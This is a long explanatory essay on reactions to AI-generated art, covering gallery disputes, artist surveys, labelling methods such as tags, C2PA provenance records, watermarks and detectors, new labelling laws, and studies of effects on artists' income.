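Photographers and other artists, including Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin, objected that AI-made work did not belong in a photography gallery. May reported that online critics called the decision "disgusting" and demanded an apology and a boycott. The Vault, a Belfast artists' collective, had already banned AI-made products from its Christmas market the previous December, arguing that AI "cannibalises" the work of low-paid creatives (The Star, *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market*, 2025).

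The gallery's chief executive, Deirdre Robb, defended the work as satirical and controversial. On 22 July, the day before the exhibition closed, the gallery stated that the views and approaches in it were the individual artists' own. It then held a public discussion with politicians and the director of the university's photography course. In Belfast Exposed's *AI, Art & Society* (2026), Robb said people needed somewhere to explore the issues "thoughtfully rather than through polarised debate".

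Satire is a good reason to show *Galatea*, but it doesn't answer the objection about training data. Sheridan used general-purpose software trained on scraped pictures. May contrasts this with Refik Anadol's 2025 installation at the Guggenheim Bilbao, which drew no comparable protest. Anadol's studio compiled its own set of 35 million architectural images for that work. May also lists other AI exhibitions that escaped a backlash, including an archive show at London's Serpentine that treated AI as a subject of study. This fits the idea that many critics object to particular uses of AI. But four or five exhibitions are too few to be sure, and a famous artist at a large museum may get an easier reception than a new graduate.

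A gallery devoted to photography could exclude generated images even if every training picture were licensed, because a photographer has to be somewhere and point a camera at something real. Some photographers now give this dependence on the real world as the reason to keep AI out, though Baudelaire criticised photography for it.

### Es Devlin's national portrait

The National Portrait Gallery in London took a more cautious approach with its commission from Es Devlin, which ran from 14 May to 27 October 2026. Adults in the UK could upload a selfie, which software turned within seconds into an animated portrait in the style of Devlin's charcoal and chalk drawings. They could then add it to a constantly changing display near the gallery's pictures of royalty and other well-known people. Victoria Siddall, the gallery's director, called it "a true portrait of the nation" in The Star's *UK artist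 seeks selfies for AI-generated 'national portrait'* (2026).

Devlin agrees with critics that something is missing when a machine draws a face. In the Associated Press article *How selfies are being turned into an ever-changing digital portrait*, she said that being present with a sitter "can't be replaced", but that she could not be present with 55 million people. If somebody invented a way to do that, she would "ditch the AI". No portraitist could have accepted a commission on that scale, so the usual worry about lost work hardly applies here. The project also included free drawing workshops.

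May defends the project mainly on consent. He writes that the AI model learned from Devlin's own drawings, and that she controlled how the results looked and was credited as the artist. The technical descriptions are less clear about the training. The gallery's announcement, published in Artdaily's *Interactive portrait of the nation by artist Es Devlin*, describes a tool "stylistically directed" on her drawings. According to Google's *Es Devlin’s ‘A National Portrait’ for the National Portrait Gallery* (2026), the work combined several technologies, including the company's Gemini Image model. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Devlin's drawings can't have been its only training data. She agreed to the use of her style, but her agreement doesn't cover any other pictures Google used to train the model.

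May also raises the worry about normalisation, though he isn't sure the argument is good. It would be stronger if other institutions cited Devlin's commission while dropping the features that made it defensible, such as her own drawings and her control over the result.

### Is the hostility a moral panic?

Some critics of the hostility think it is misdirected. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, compare much of the public anger at AI to a moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when the media exaggerate a fairly small incident. Public figures then condemn a group as a threat to society, and the authorities respond with controls that often outlast the scare. The outrage far exceeds the harm and distracts people from the problems that made them anxious.

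They argue that "AI" makes a poor target for blame because the word can refer to a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or an imagined superintelligence. People who treat all of these as one powerful agent overlook the companies and managers who make the decisions. For example, an illustrator might blame AI for a lost job when an executive chose to cut the art budget.

Luccioni and LaCroix also think this kind of anger helps AI companies. Company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, and a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful to investors. Fear can also lead governments to impose expensive licensing rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small competitors.

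Artists' complaints are often specific, which is the obvious reply to the charge of panic. The plaintiffs in *Andersen v. Stability AI* are suing four companies over particular models. Illustrators object to training without permission, to clients who generate the early sketches and to employers who insist that staff use AI. Luccioni and LaCroix largely accept this. They count copyright lawsuits among the direct political reactions to real harms, and they call artists' wholesale rejection of AI understandable, since employers press artists to use it while audiences may stop trusting those who do. They also cite reports of freelance costume designers, game animators and children's illustrators who have lost some or all of their work. If those losses are widespread, "panic" is the wrong word for artists' reaction.

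Their criticism applies better to loosely worded rules. An exhibitor can't tell whether San Diego Comic-Con's ban on material that AI had created "partially or wholly" covers using a generative tool to remove a stray hair. A rule that names image generators and lists the forbidden uses would avoid much of this confusion.

The claim that protest helps AI companies has less support. Luccioni and LaCroix give a plausible mechanism, but no evidence that artists' anger has raised any company's value or changed a law in its favour. Generators have also become very capable, so an illustrator who says that a program can now do many of her commissions may be describing her market accurately, even if an AI company would like to quote her in an advertisement.

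### Seventeen painters in China

Artists' views of generators can also change a great deal while their complaints about copyright remain. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. The painters, recruited through social media, were 11 professionals and six hobbyists aged 19 to 34. Each year they rated a set of statements from 0 to 10 and were interviewed for 45 to 60 minutes. Thirteen remained in the study at the end.

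Only one painter reported using generative AI in 2021, and another recalled that it felt "like a toy". Attitudes worsened in 2022, when AI-made pictures spread across social media and painters called them "garbage" and "worthless collages". Over the next two years, the painters' overall attitude to using generative AI in creative work improved sharply, and they worried much less that it would make everyone's art look the same. But their concern about copyright and authorship kept rising until it was close to the maximum.

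| Average score out of 10 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using generative AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

Professionals ended up more positive than hobbyists, with scores of about 8 and 6, and less worried about falling demand for their work. This is a little surprising, since they had more income to lose. They may have learned to use the tools well, or they may have had to accept them because their workplaces expected it. Meng and colleagues found that peer pressure often led to "reluctant adoption", so a high score does not always mean that a painter would have chosen to work with AI.

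The sample is also very small, and three of the four painters who dropped out were professionals. If they left because they disliked AI or had lost work to it, the later averages would look too favourable. Jiang and colleagues found strong dislike of generative AI among professionals, but the contrast may have as much to do with recruitment as with nationality. In 2021, before most artists had a reason to be angry about generative AI, the Chinese painters signed up to answer questions about it for five years.

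## The case for labelling AI-made work, and how labels work

A platform can also accept AI-made work if the uploader labels it. Labels let people who enjoy generated pictures find them, people who dislike them filter them out, and clients who want a hand-painted book cover avoid paying for a generated one. Epic Games took this approach with Fab, an online shop where game developers buy 3D models, textures and sounds. According to Epic Games' *Fab, Epic’s new unified content marketplace, launches today*, each product page shows whether generative AI was used to make the product, and buyers can include or exclude such products when they search.

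Supporters of labels mainly want to prevent deception, which also bothers many critics of AI art. They can argue for labels without settling whether a generated picture is art or who its author is. Labels may also encourage honesty, because someone who uses a generator has to lie to show the result in a human-made-only gallery, but can follow the rules of a gallery that asks for a label.

This advantage shrinks if labelling reduces sales. People tend to value a picture less once they believe AI made it, so a seller who admits to using a generator may lose sales to one who hides it. Labels also don't resolve some complaints. Labelling a Stable Diffusion picture doesn't compensate the artists whose work went into the training data, and the San Diego Comic-Con protesters rejected a rule that already required disclosure.

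### A survey of 459 artists

Artists were divided enough in 2023 that some compromise seemed possible. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed adults who were artists or worked in the arts. Between March and September 2023, the team recruited 252 people through social media, emails to artists' groups and flyers at the University of Vermont. The survey company Qualtrics then supplied another 264 from its panel. After dropping incomplete answers, the team had 459 responses.

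About 62 percent agreed that AI art models threaten art workers, 45 percent agreed that the models are a positive development for art, and 22 percent agreed with both statements. Artists who had used a generator were less likely to see a threat. In *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness*, Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson (2025) summarise the survey and add that photographers and designers were more favourable than sculptors and craft workers.

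The survey also asked participants to imagine somebody had used a generator to make a picture recognisably in their style. Forty-one percent agreed that the picture should belong to the artist whose style it was, 39 percent to the person who used the generator, and 27 percent to the model's creators. Participants rated each option separately, so some agreed with more than one.

The largest majority, 80 percent, thought companies should have to disclose in detail which art and images they use for training. The survey had no question about whether people who upload generated pictures should label them, so this result doesn't show support for AI labels. An artist could want full disclosure from Stability AI and still want generated pictures off ArtStation. The survey also included only nine illustrators, and the generators of 2023 were much weaker competitors than today's.

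### AI tags

An AI tag is the simplest kind of label. When a seller uploads a picture or 3D model, the site asks whether generative AI was used to make it. If the seller says yes, the site shows the tag on the product page and hides the item from people who have chosen to filter AI-made work out of their searches. The site stores the tag in its database rather than in the file, so the tag is lost when somebody downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

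The site also has to define how much AI use requires a tag. Fab's licence agreement, as quoted in a reply in the forum thread *AI image use*, requires one when "a material portion of the Content is generated with Generative AI Programs", and gives characters and backgrounds as examples. A hand-painted knight in front of a generated forest would therefore need the tag. Sellers don't need it for enlarging an image with AI, or for tools that only work on what is already there, such as content-aware fill, which patches a gap to match its surroundings.

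The rule is less clear when AI helped at an earlier stage. A seller, enderSFD, started the thread by asking whether a 3D sword modelled by hand from an AI-made reference picture counts as AI-generated. The reply quoted the rule without answering. Under the rule's wording, the sword probably needs no tag because a person built all of the final model, but the design might be what a buyer cares about.

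Another seller, in *Question About 'AI-Generated' Tag Policy for Code Templates*, could not tell whether the rule covered computer code that AI had partly written. The seller wanted to comply, but wondered who would buy something with an "AI-generated" label, and decided to rewrite all the modules that AI had mostly written. The rule discouraged AI use here, but an honest seller took on a good deal of work that a dishonest one could have skipped.

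*Introducing the NoAI and CreatedWithAI tags* explains that Epic Games introduced the two tags together on the Unreal Engine Marketplace, Fab's predecessor. The NoAI tag asks AI developers not to train on a product, and its name is easy to confuse with CreatedWithAI. One user noted in *AI content spam* that many products carried both tags, meaning their sellers had used AI but didn't want anyone else to train AI on the results.

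### The seller with 41,000 uploads

Self-declared tags can fail badly, as they did on Fab. Ronan Mahon, a 3D artist, drew attention to a seller who had uploaded more than 38,000 AI-generated models, many of them crude buildings. Around 10,000 had no AI tag, according to 80 Level's *This One Fab User Has Over 38,000 AI-Generated Assets*, so a buyer who filtered out AI work would still have had thousands of them in the search results. Mahon pointed out that the missing tags were the seller's only breach of Fab's rules.

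The total had reached 41,000 by the time Epic Games responded. In its *Update on products generated with AI*, the company apologised and said it had removed the seller's work. It promised to make every seller answer the AI question before publishing, to add detection software and to improve the form for reporting untagged products. It also planned to let its staff add missing tags, and was considering a daily limit on uploads.

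Not all the users who replied were convinced. One doubted that people who flood a shop with generated models would admit it if the label reduced their sales, and asked how Epic would settle a dispute when a seller denied using AI, saying "It's my word against theirs". Others proposed a fee for each listing, and one calculated that a $5 fee would have cost this seller $205,000. A user born in South America objected that such a fee could shut out talented people in poorer countries. A fee or a daily limit would at least slow mass uploading without anyone having to prove how a model was made.

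80 Level's *Epic Games Adresses AI-Generated Content Plaguing Fab* reported that Epic kept AI-made work on Fab and left the AI filter off by default. Some artists had asked for the system used by Cubebrush, a rival shop where buyers can reach AI-made products only through a direct link. Buyers who discover undisclosed AI use may also have trouble getting a refund. In *What is the refund policy for assets generated with AI*, Boomer64 asked whether a seller's breach of the disclosure rule would justify a late refund. The person who replied didn't know and suggested reporting the product.

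### Provenance records

A provenance record travels inside the picture file, unlike a tag. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. Users see the records under the name Content Credentials. When an artist exports a painting with the feature switched on, software does roughly the following:

1. It writes a list of claims about the file, such as which program produced it, when, what edits the artist made and whether a generative tool was among them.
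2. It calculates a hash of the picture, which is a short number computed from all of its data. A common method, SHA-256, always gives a number 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. It signs the claims and the hash with a private key, a secret number that normally belongs to the software company. A certificate attached to the record identifies the key's owner.

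Anyone can then check the record with free software. The record contains a SHA-256 hash of the picture's data, which the software compares with a hash of the file it has received. The software also verifies the signature with a public key and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. The check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the list of claims since the record was signed.

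A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed its claims and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the claims are true or complete. An artist could generate a picture in one program, display it on a second screen and copy it by hand in Photoshop. The record would correctly list hours of brushwork but leave out the generator. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it to sign a picture it had not taken.

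The records can still be useful to artists, because faking a long and believable editing history takes more effort than leaving a box unticked. They also let an honest artist disclose exactly what AI did. A client could see that an illustrator used a generative tool once, near the end, instead of guessing what "AI-assisted" means.

### Meta's label on real photographs

A detailed record can easily turn into a misleading label. In May 2024, Meta began labelling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI", based partly on C2PA records and similar data in the files. Photographers soon found the label on photographs they had taken with ordinary cameras. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, got it on a picture of a basketball game he had shot on film decades earlier. He suspected a change to Adobe's cropping tool was responsible.

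Some photographers had used a generative tool only to remove a small blemish. The data in their files correctly recorded an AI edit, but Meta's label didn't show the extent of the edit, so a retouched photograph was labelled like a wholly generated one. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which viewers could click for an explanation. In September, for pictures that AI had only edited, it moved the label to a menu.

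The system also penalised people who left the data in place. Copying a fully generated picture into a new file could remove the data, and the picture would then avoid the label unless Meta had another way of recognising it. A rule like Fab's "material portion" would have spared the photographers, but to apply it Meta would have needed to know how much of each picture the AI tool had changed.

### Watermarks

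A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the attached data is gone. In a simple scheme, the generator adds a secret pattern that changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to see. Detection software multiplies the picture's pixel values by the same pattern and adds up the results. The positive and negative results mostly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but a marked one gets a clearly higher total. Google's SynthID doesn't use a fixed pattern, but trains one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it.

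The company that runs a generator usually controls who can read its watermark, because anyone who knows exactly how the detector works can more easily remove or forge the mark. Google lets people upload a picture to its Gemini app and ask whether it carries a SynthID mark. If the app finds none, the picture could still have come from a generator whose mark Google's software can't read.

Good watermarks survive ordinary handling, such as JPEG compression, moderate cropping and screenshots. Heavy shrinking or painting over much of the picture can destroy them. Researchers have also removed watermarks by adding random noise to a picture and having a second image generator clean it up. The result looks almost the same, but the second generator has redrawn the fine detail that held the mark. Stable Diffusion's watermark was easier to avoid, because the original public code added it in a separate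 step after making the picture, and users could delete that step.

A watermark also doesn't show how much AI contributed. If an artist asks Gemini to clean up a scan of her pencil drawing, the new file can carry Google's watermark even though she drew every line. A moderator who treated the watermark as proof that AI made the image would be wrong.

### Detection software

Detection software is designed to recognise AI-made images without help from the uploader or the generator. Its developers train it on many human-made and AI-made pictures, and it learns statistical differences, including some that people can't see. It gives each new picture a score, and the site chooses the threshold at which it flags pictures. A low threshold catches more AI-made images but also flags more human work.

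Anna Ha, Josephine Passananti and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested five such programs on several hundred pictures in 2024. The best, Hive's, was right about 98 percent of the time. It missed about 3 percent of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged none of the human-made ones, although some of the other programs flagged a large share of them. Hive's program did worse on images the team had altered to fool it. The tests covered the image generators of the time, and detectors need retraining as new generators appear. Because the test included only a few hundred human works, the program's actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

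Even that rate can cause trouble on a large site. Suppose artists upload 10,000 pictures in a week and 500 are AI-made. A detector that misses 3 percent of these will catch 485. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,500 human-made pictures, that adds 95, so about one in six flagged pictures is human-made. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, almost half of the flagged pictures would be human-made. A site can reasonably use such software to choose which uploads moderators review, but removing every flagged picture would punish many artists who had done nothing wrong.

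Epic has been more pessimistic about detecting AI in thumbnails for Fortnite games. In PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games clarifies position on AI thumbnails as detection becomes more difficult*, Dan Walsh, a product management director, explained why the company doesn't police AI-made ones, saying that looking for AI would "probably" become "unenforceable" as the pictures improved. A thumbnail only advertises a game, so Epic can ignore how somebody made it. On Fab, the asset itself is for sale, so Epic can't ignore AI use there without giving up on labels.

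### One painting from studio to screenshot

An illustrator paints a castle in Photoshop with Content Credentials switched on. She fills a narrow strip of sky with a generative tool that adds a watermark. The file she exports has a valid provenance record that lists both her painting and her use of AI.

The illustrator uploads the file to a portfolio site, which makes a smaller copy for faster loading. Many sites discard the attached data when they do this. If the site keeps the old record, its hash no longer matches the new file and the check fails. A site that supports C2PA can avoid this by signing a new record that describes the resizing and refers to the original. She also ticks the site's AI box, although under a "material portion" rule she might reasonably decide not to.

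A fan then takes a screenshot and posts it on a forum. The fan's computer creates a new file from what is on the screen, without the record or the tag.

| | Exported file | Copy on portfolio site | Screenshot on forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Valid | Usually missing or broken, unless the site signs a new one | Gone |
| Watermark in the sky | Readable with the right software | Probably readable | Possibly readable, unless the fan cropped out the sky |
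| AI tag | None yet | On the page, if she ticked the box | Gone |
| Detection score | Available, but may be wrong | May differ after compression | May differ again |

The screenshot has also lost the record of the work she did by hand. A forum member who sees it can't easily tell it from a fully painted castle or a fully generated one. Some services keep a copy of the record online and use a watermark or a visual fingerprint to find it again. This can work well, but only if the artist's software stored the record and the forum looks for it.

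### What the law requires

The EU, California and China have all made some labelling compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Its labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (Kovalchuk, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

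Providers must put a machine-readable mark on generated pictures and give people a way to detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow them to use watermarks, signed data or a combination. Small corrections, such as removing dust or adjusting colours, don't require a mark, but adding an object that changes a picture's meaning does. The Commission also counts completing the edge of an image as a minor edit, so the illustrator's strip of sky might not need a mark. AI-made sketches used in a film or game studio's production process don't need one unless they are part of the final output.

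Deployers have to add a visible label to deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-made or altered content that could pass as authentic. An invented person can count if they could plausibly exist. A dragon doesn't count, and the Commission excludes cartoons of historical events and imaginary castles in video games. Many of the fantasy pictures at the centre of artists' complaints therefore need no visible label, although they must still carry an invisible mark from the generator. If a deepfake is part of an obviously artistic work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

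The Act's labelling rules also don't cover everyone involved. A hobbyist who generates pictures purely for personal use is not a deployer, nor is an art site that only hosts other people's work. The Commission encourages such sites to preserve the marks but can't require it under Article 50. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer either. By the same reasoning, a freelancer who chooses to use a generator, rather than the client, would probably be responsible for any deepfake label.

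The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

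California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it on 30 September. Providers must embed hidden data in each picture that identifies the company, the system and the time the picture was made. They must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made something. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version applies to any provider whose generator is publicly available in the state, while the old one covered only providers with over a million monthly users. The new version also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Breaking the law can cost $5,000 a day, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

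From 1 January 2027, California's *AB 2713* bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping data about the system that made a picture, as long as the data follows a widely adopted standard and keeping it is technically feasible. This should fix part of the problem in the castle example, if the portfolio site is large enough to fall under the law. But platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, so the artist's name could still disappear from the record. Duties for camera makers begin in 2028.

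China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are the most demanding for platforms. AI services must add a visible label to most generated pictures and hidden data to the file. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it. Platforms must check for the hidden data and, if they find it, tell viewers that the picture is AI-made. If only the user has declared it, they must say that the picture may be AI-made. If they find only other signs of AI, they must say that they suspect it is. A user can ask an AI service for a picture without the visible label, but is then responsible for adding one before posting it.

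### What a missing label means

All of these systems are better at identifying some AI-made pictures than at showing that the rest are human-made. If a gallery has 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-made, and uploaders label 70 percent of the AI-made ones, then 90 of the 790 unlabelled pictures, or about 11 percent, are AI-made. If uploaders label only 40 percent, the figure rises to about 20 percent. In general, if *a* is the share of pictures that are AI-made and *c* is the share of those that have a label, the AI-made share of the unlabelled pictures is *a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*), which is zero only when every AI-made picture has a label.

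Viewers who use the filter still see fewer AI-made images, which may be enough for casual browsing. Unlabelled images matter more to buyers, because the people most likely to leave off a label are those who expect to gain from hiding their use of AI. DeviantArt asks members to label AI-made images and lets visitors hide them, but artists there have complained for years about unlabelled ones. ArtStation's filters also depend on what uploaders declare. On Fab, one user complained in *Update on products generated with AI* that many AI sellers had moved from textures to sounds and 3D models, often without proper tags, and that reporting them had never worked.

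Labels could make viewers too trusting of unlabelled pictures. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. Viewers may make the same mistake with pictures, although judging whether a headline is true is a different task from judging whether a person made a picture.

The new laws will narrow the gap slowly. The EU rules don't require anyone to mark pictures generated before August 2026, so four years of AI-made images can keep circulating without marks. People also have copies of Stable Diffusion from 2022 on their computers, and the law can't add watermarking to those copies. An art director who needs to be sure that a person painted a cover will have to ask for other evidence, such as the artist's sketches and layered files or a certificate for human-made work,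 because a missing label won't prove it.

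## Effects on artists' work and income

Critics of image generators expect them to take work away from artists. Defenders expect artists who use them to find new kinds of work or finish more pieces. Supporters of labels often hope for a split market, in which some clients buy cheap generated pictures and others keep paying for work by people. These outcomes could all happen at once. For example, a games studio might stop ordering early sketches from freelancers, hire someone to direct its generators and still commission the cover from a painter.

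Illustrators' average income can fall because clients order fewer pictures, clients pay less for each one, or more illustrators compete for the work. Suppose clients order 1,000 pictures a year at an average of £400 each from 100 illustrators, who earn £4,000 on average. If orders and fees both fall by 10 percent and the number of illustrators rises by 10 percent, average income drops by 26 percent, to about £2,950. Each of the three changes is fairly small, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

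### What 378 artists reported

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Harry Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited 35 of them by handing out flyers at an artists' convention and asking trusted contacts to pass the survey on. The other 343 came through Bluesky, Twitter, Discord and other online networks, and had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the survey. Participants were unpaid. Three quarters made their living mainly from art, and well over half lived in the United States.

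Eighty-five percent of respondents never used generative AI in their work, and 99 percent disliked it. Ninety percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, 75 percent said their job or client base had become less secure, and 61 percent reported disruption to their employment or business. Fifty-four percent said it had lowered their income, and 43 percent gave a neutral answer.

The gap between 90 and 54 percent is plausible because an illustrator who loses a book cover may keep up her income for a while by finding another job or working longer hours, even with fewer offers to choose from. Others had already lost a great deal. One art director and concept artist wrote "They fired me", and a graphic designer was living on a single contract that was too specialised to replace easily.

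The portfolio checks show that the respondents were artists, but not that they were typical. Most heard of the survey through an illustrator's online network, and the invitation said it was about AI's impact on their workplaces. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, people with strong complaints had more reason to answer. Adobe, which sells generative tools, got almost the opposite result in 2025, with 86 percent of 16,000 "creators" in eight countries using generative AI, according to *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026). A later Adobe survey, *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026), put 41 percent of creatives in a "pragmatic middle" that was open to AI but not fully convinced. Neither company customers nor an illustrator's contacts are a random sample of artists, so the percentages can't be read as shares of the whole profession.

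### Pressure from employers and clients

Roughly a third of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI. Another third said their bosses or clients discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. The encouragement came mostly from employers, who expected AI to save time. An animator said using it was "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". A third of the artists said they now had less time to finish a task, although 65 percent had noticed no change.

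Freelancers were more likely to have clients who forbade AI. These clients worried about copyright, confidentiality, quality and their own reputation. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while the advertising clients were more relaxed. Another artist warned that art directors would "blacklist immediately" any illustrator they caught using AI, so freelancers can lose work by using it as well as by refusing to.

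Fifty-seven percent of respondents felt that AI had weakened their bargaining position, while 6 percent felt it had strengthened it. Only 12 percent belonged to a union.

A minority, 17 percent, felt positive about the future of their careers. Some expected the disruption to pass or thought they could adapt, and one illustrator and traditional printer said that the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers". That experience is consistent with a split market, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how many artists gained customers, or whether the new customers made up for those who left.

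### A stock-image site lets AI in

Sales records can show what buyers did without relying on artists to judge why they lost work. Stock-image sites, which sell subscriptions to large libraries of pictures, keep such records. In December 2022, one of the biggest announced that people could sell AI-made images there if they labelled them. It kept AI out of "branded" pictures, such as a photograph of a Starbucks café, mainly because of copyright worries.

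Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this split in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* to estimate the new policy's effects. They sorted about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists into 1,841 small markets, each based on a search term such as "tennis ball". In 395 of these markets, the images were mainly branded.

Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in markets that allowed AI images with the change in those that didn't. Suppose AI images are allowed in the market for tennis-ball pictures but not in the market for branded pictures. Monthly sales of tennis-ball pictures made without AI fall from 100 to 60, while sales of branded pictures fall from 100 to 90. The fall in branded sales presumably has another cause, such as a weak advertising market, that would also have affected tennis-ball pictures. Without the policy, tennis-ball sales would have been about 90, so the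 policy cut them by a third. This method works only if sales in the two kinds of market would have moved together without the policy. Goldberg and Lam found that they had done so before the change.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same project. The table shows each version's estimates of the effect of admitting AI-made images.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
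|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 paper's summary gives increases of 78 percent for images and 39 percent for sales. Those are the raw coefficients from a calculation that used logarithms, and the table converts them to percentages.)

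The versions give quite different estimates of growth but similar estimates of losses for sellers who worked without AI. Buyers bought more images overall but fewer from these sellers. This is fairly strong evidence that many buyers treated AI-made images as substitutes, even though the site labelled them. Competition for each sale also increased. In the 2025 paper, the share of new non-AI images that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, compared with an average of about a third.

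Goldberg and Lam also estimated image quality, using a program trained on sales from before AI arrived to predict which new images would sell. Quality rose slightly even among images made without AI, which suggests that the weaker sellers left. In Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Goldberg said that sellers who were already uncompetitive are "being squeezed out", and he wasn't sure whether that was bad. Buyers may have gained less than it first appeared. AI added variety, according to the 2025 paper, but according to the newer abstract, AI-made images cluster closely together, which could limit their value.

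The number of sellers who didn't use AI fell by about 20 percent in markets for pictures of people and 24 percent in other markets. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam think this may help photographers who hire real models. The difference is small, though, and the data end in early 2024.

The study can't show how much income anyone lost. The site charges the same price for nearly every image, so competition couldn't push prices down. Goldberg and Lam could see whether each image had sold at least once, but not how often. A seller who switched entirely to AI is also no longer counted among those working without it, so the 29 percent fall includes people who may be earning more. If some photographers moved into branded pictures to escape the competition, the comparison would exaggerate the decline elsewhere.

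Stock images are also a poor guide to commissions because they are quite different from, for example, a portrait of a client's own role-playing character. For stock images, the artist receives a third of the net price, or about $1 a month for each picture used by a customer who pays $30 for ten.

### Freelance design and illustration

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a freelance marketplace where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. They compared graphic designers and others in occupations exposed to image generators with freelancers in less exposed ones, such as video editing and data entry, before and after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Designers' monthly contracts fell by about 2 percent and their earnings by about 5 percent relative to the comparison group, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Across the whole study, which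 also covered writers after ChatGPT's release, freelancers with the best records lost the most. This may be because clients saw less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation when a cheaper freelancer using AI could produce similar work.

These losses are modest, but the data cover only the first six to eight months after each release, and the effect was still growing at the end of that period. Another study of Upwork, by Jing Liu and colleagues (2023), found fewer jobs in writing and coding but no such drop in image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) points out the contradiction with Hui and colleagues' results. Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers' contracts and earnings, while Liu and colleagues counted jobs and clients.

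Demirci and colleagues (2025) later found a larger fall, estimating that image generators reduced job posts for image creation by 17 percent relative to posts for more manual work, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the decline was in posts for graphic design and 3D modelling. Job posts measure demand more directly than earnings do, but researchers can't tell from a missing post whether the client used a generator, hired a former employee or dropped the project.

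The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of OpenAI and Upwork. Art and illustration made up 1.10 percent of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026, down from 1.24 percent a year earlier, a relative drop of about 11 percent. The number of these jobs may not have fallen, because the paper doesn't give total posts, and growth of 13 percent in the total would have offset the smaller share. Art and illustration made up a much larger share of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample, at almost 6 percent.

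Some of the same report's findings support defenders of AI. Video and animation rose by 1.38 percentage points to almost 10 percent of posts. Fixed-price jobs that involved AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than others of the same type. AI-related contracts paid only 1.5 percent more per hour, but freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours on them, so the extra money seems to come mostly from bigger projects. These averages cover every kind of work on Upwork, including chatbot development. An illustrator who has lost book cover work can't necessarily take a job that combines generated video, editing and motion graphics.

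Adobe also argues, in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), that AI is shifting creative work from producing first drafts towards choosing and directing. It reports that demand for dedicated creative roles rose between two rounds of American job advertisements six months apart. Adobe has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Six months is also a short period, and advertised staff jobs could rise while freelance commissions fall.

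### What happens to fees

Clients can pay less for illustration without ordering less of it. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) compared Upwork job categories that were more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, the hourly rates freelancers asked for better predicted whom clients hired in the most exposed categories, while the skills and experience in their profiles predicted it less well. The study covers AI-exposed work in general, but if the result holds for illustration, artists who have spent years building a reputation would have less of an advantage in getting hired.

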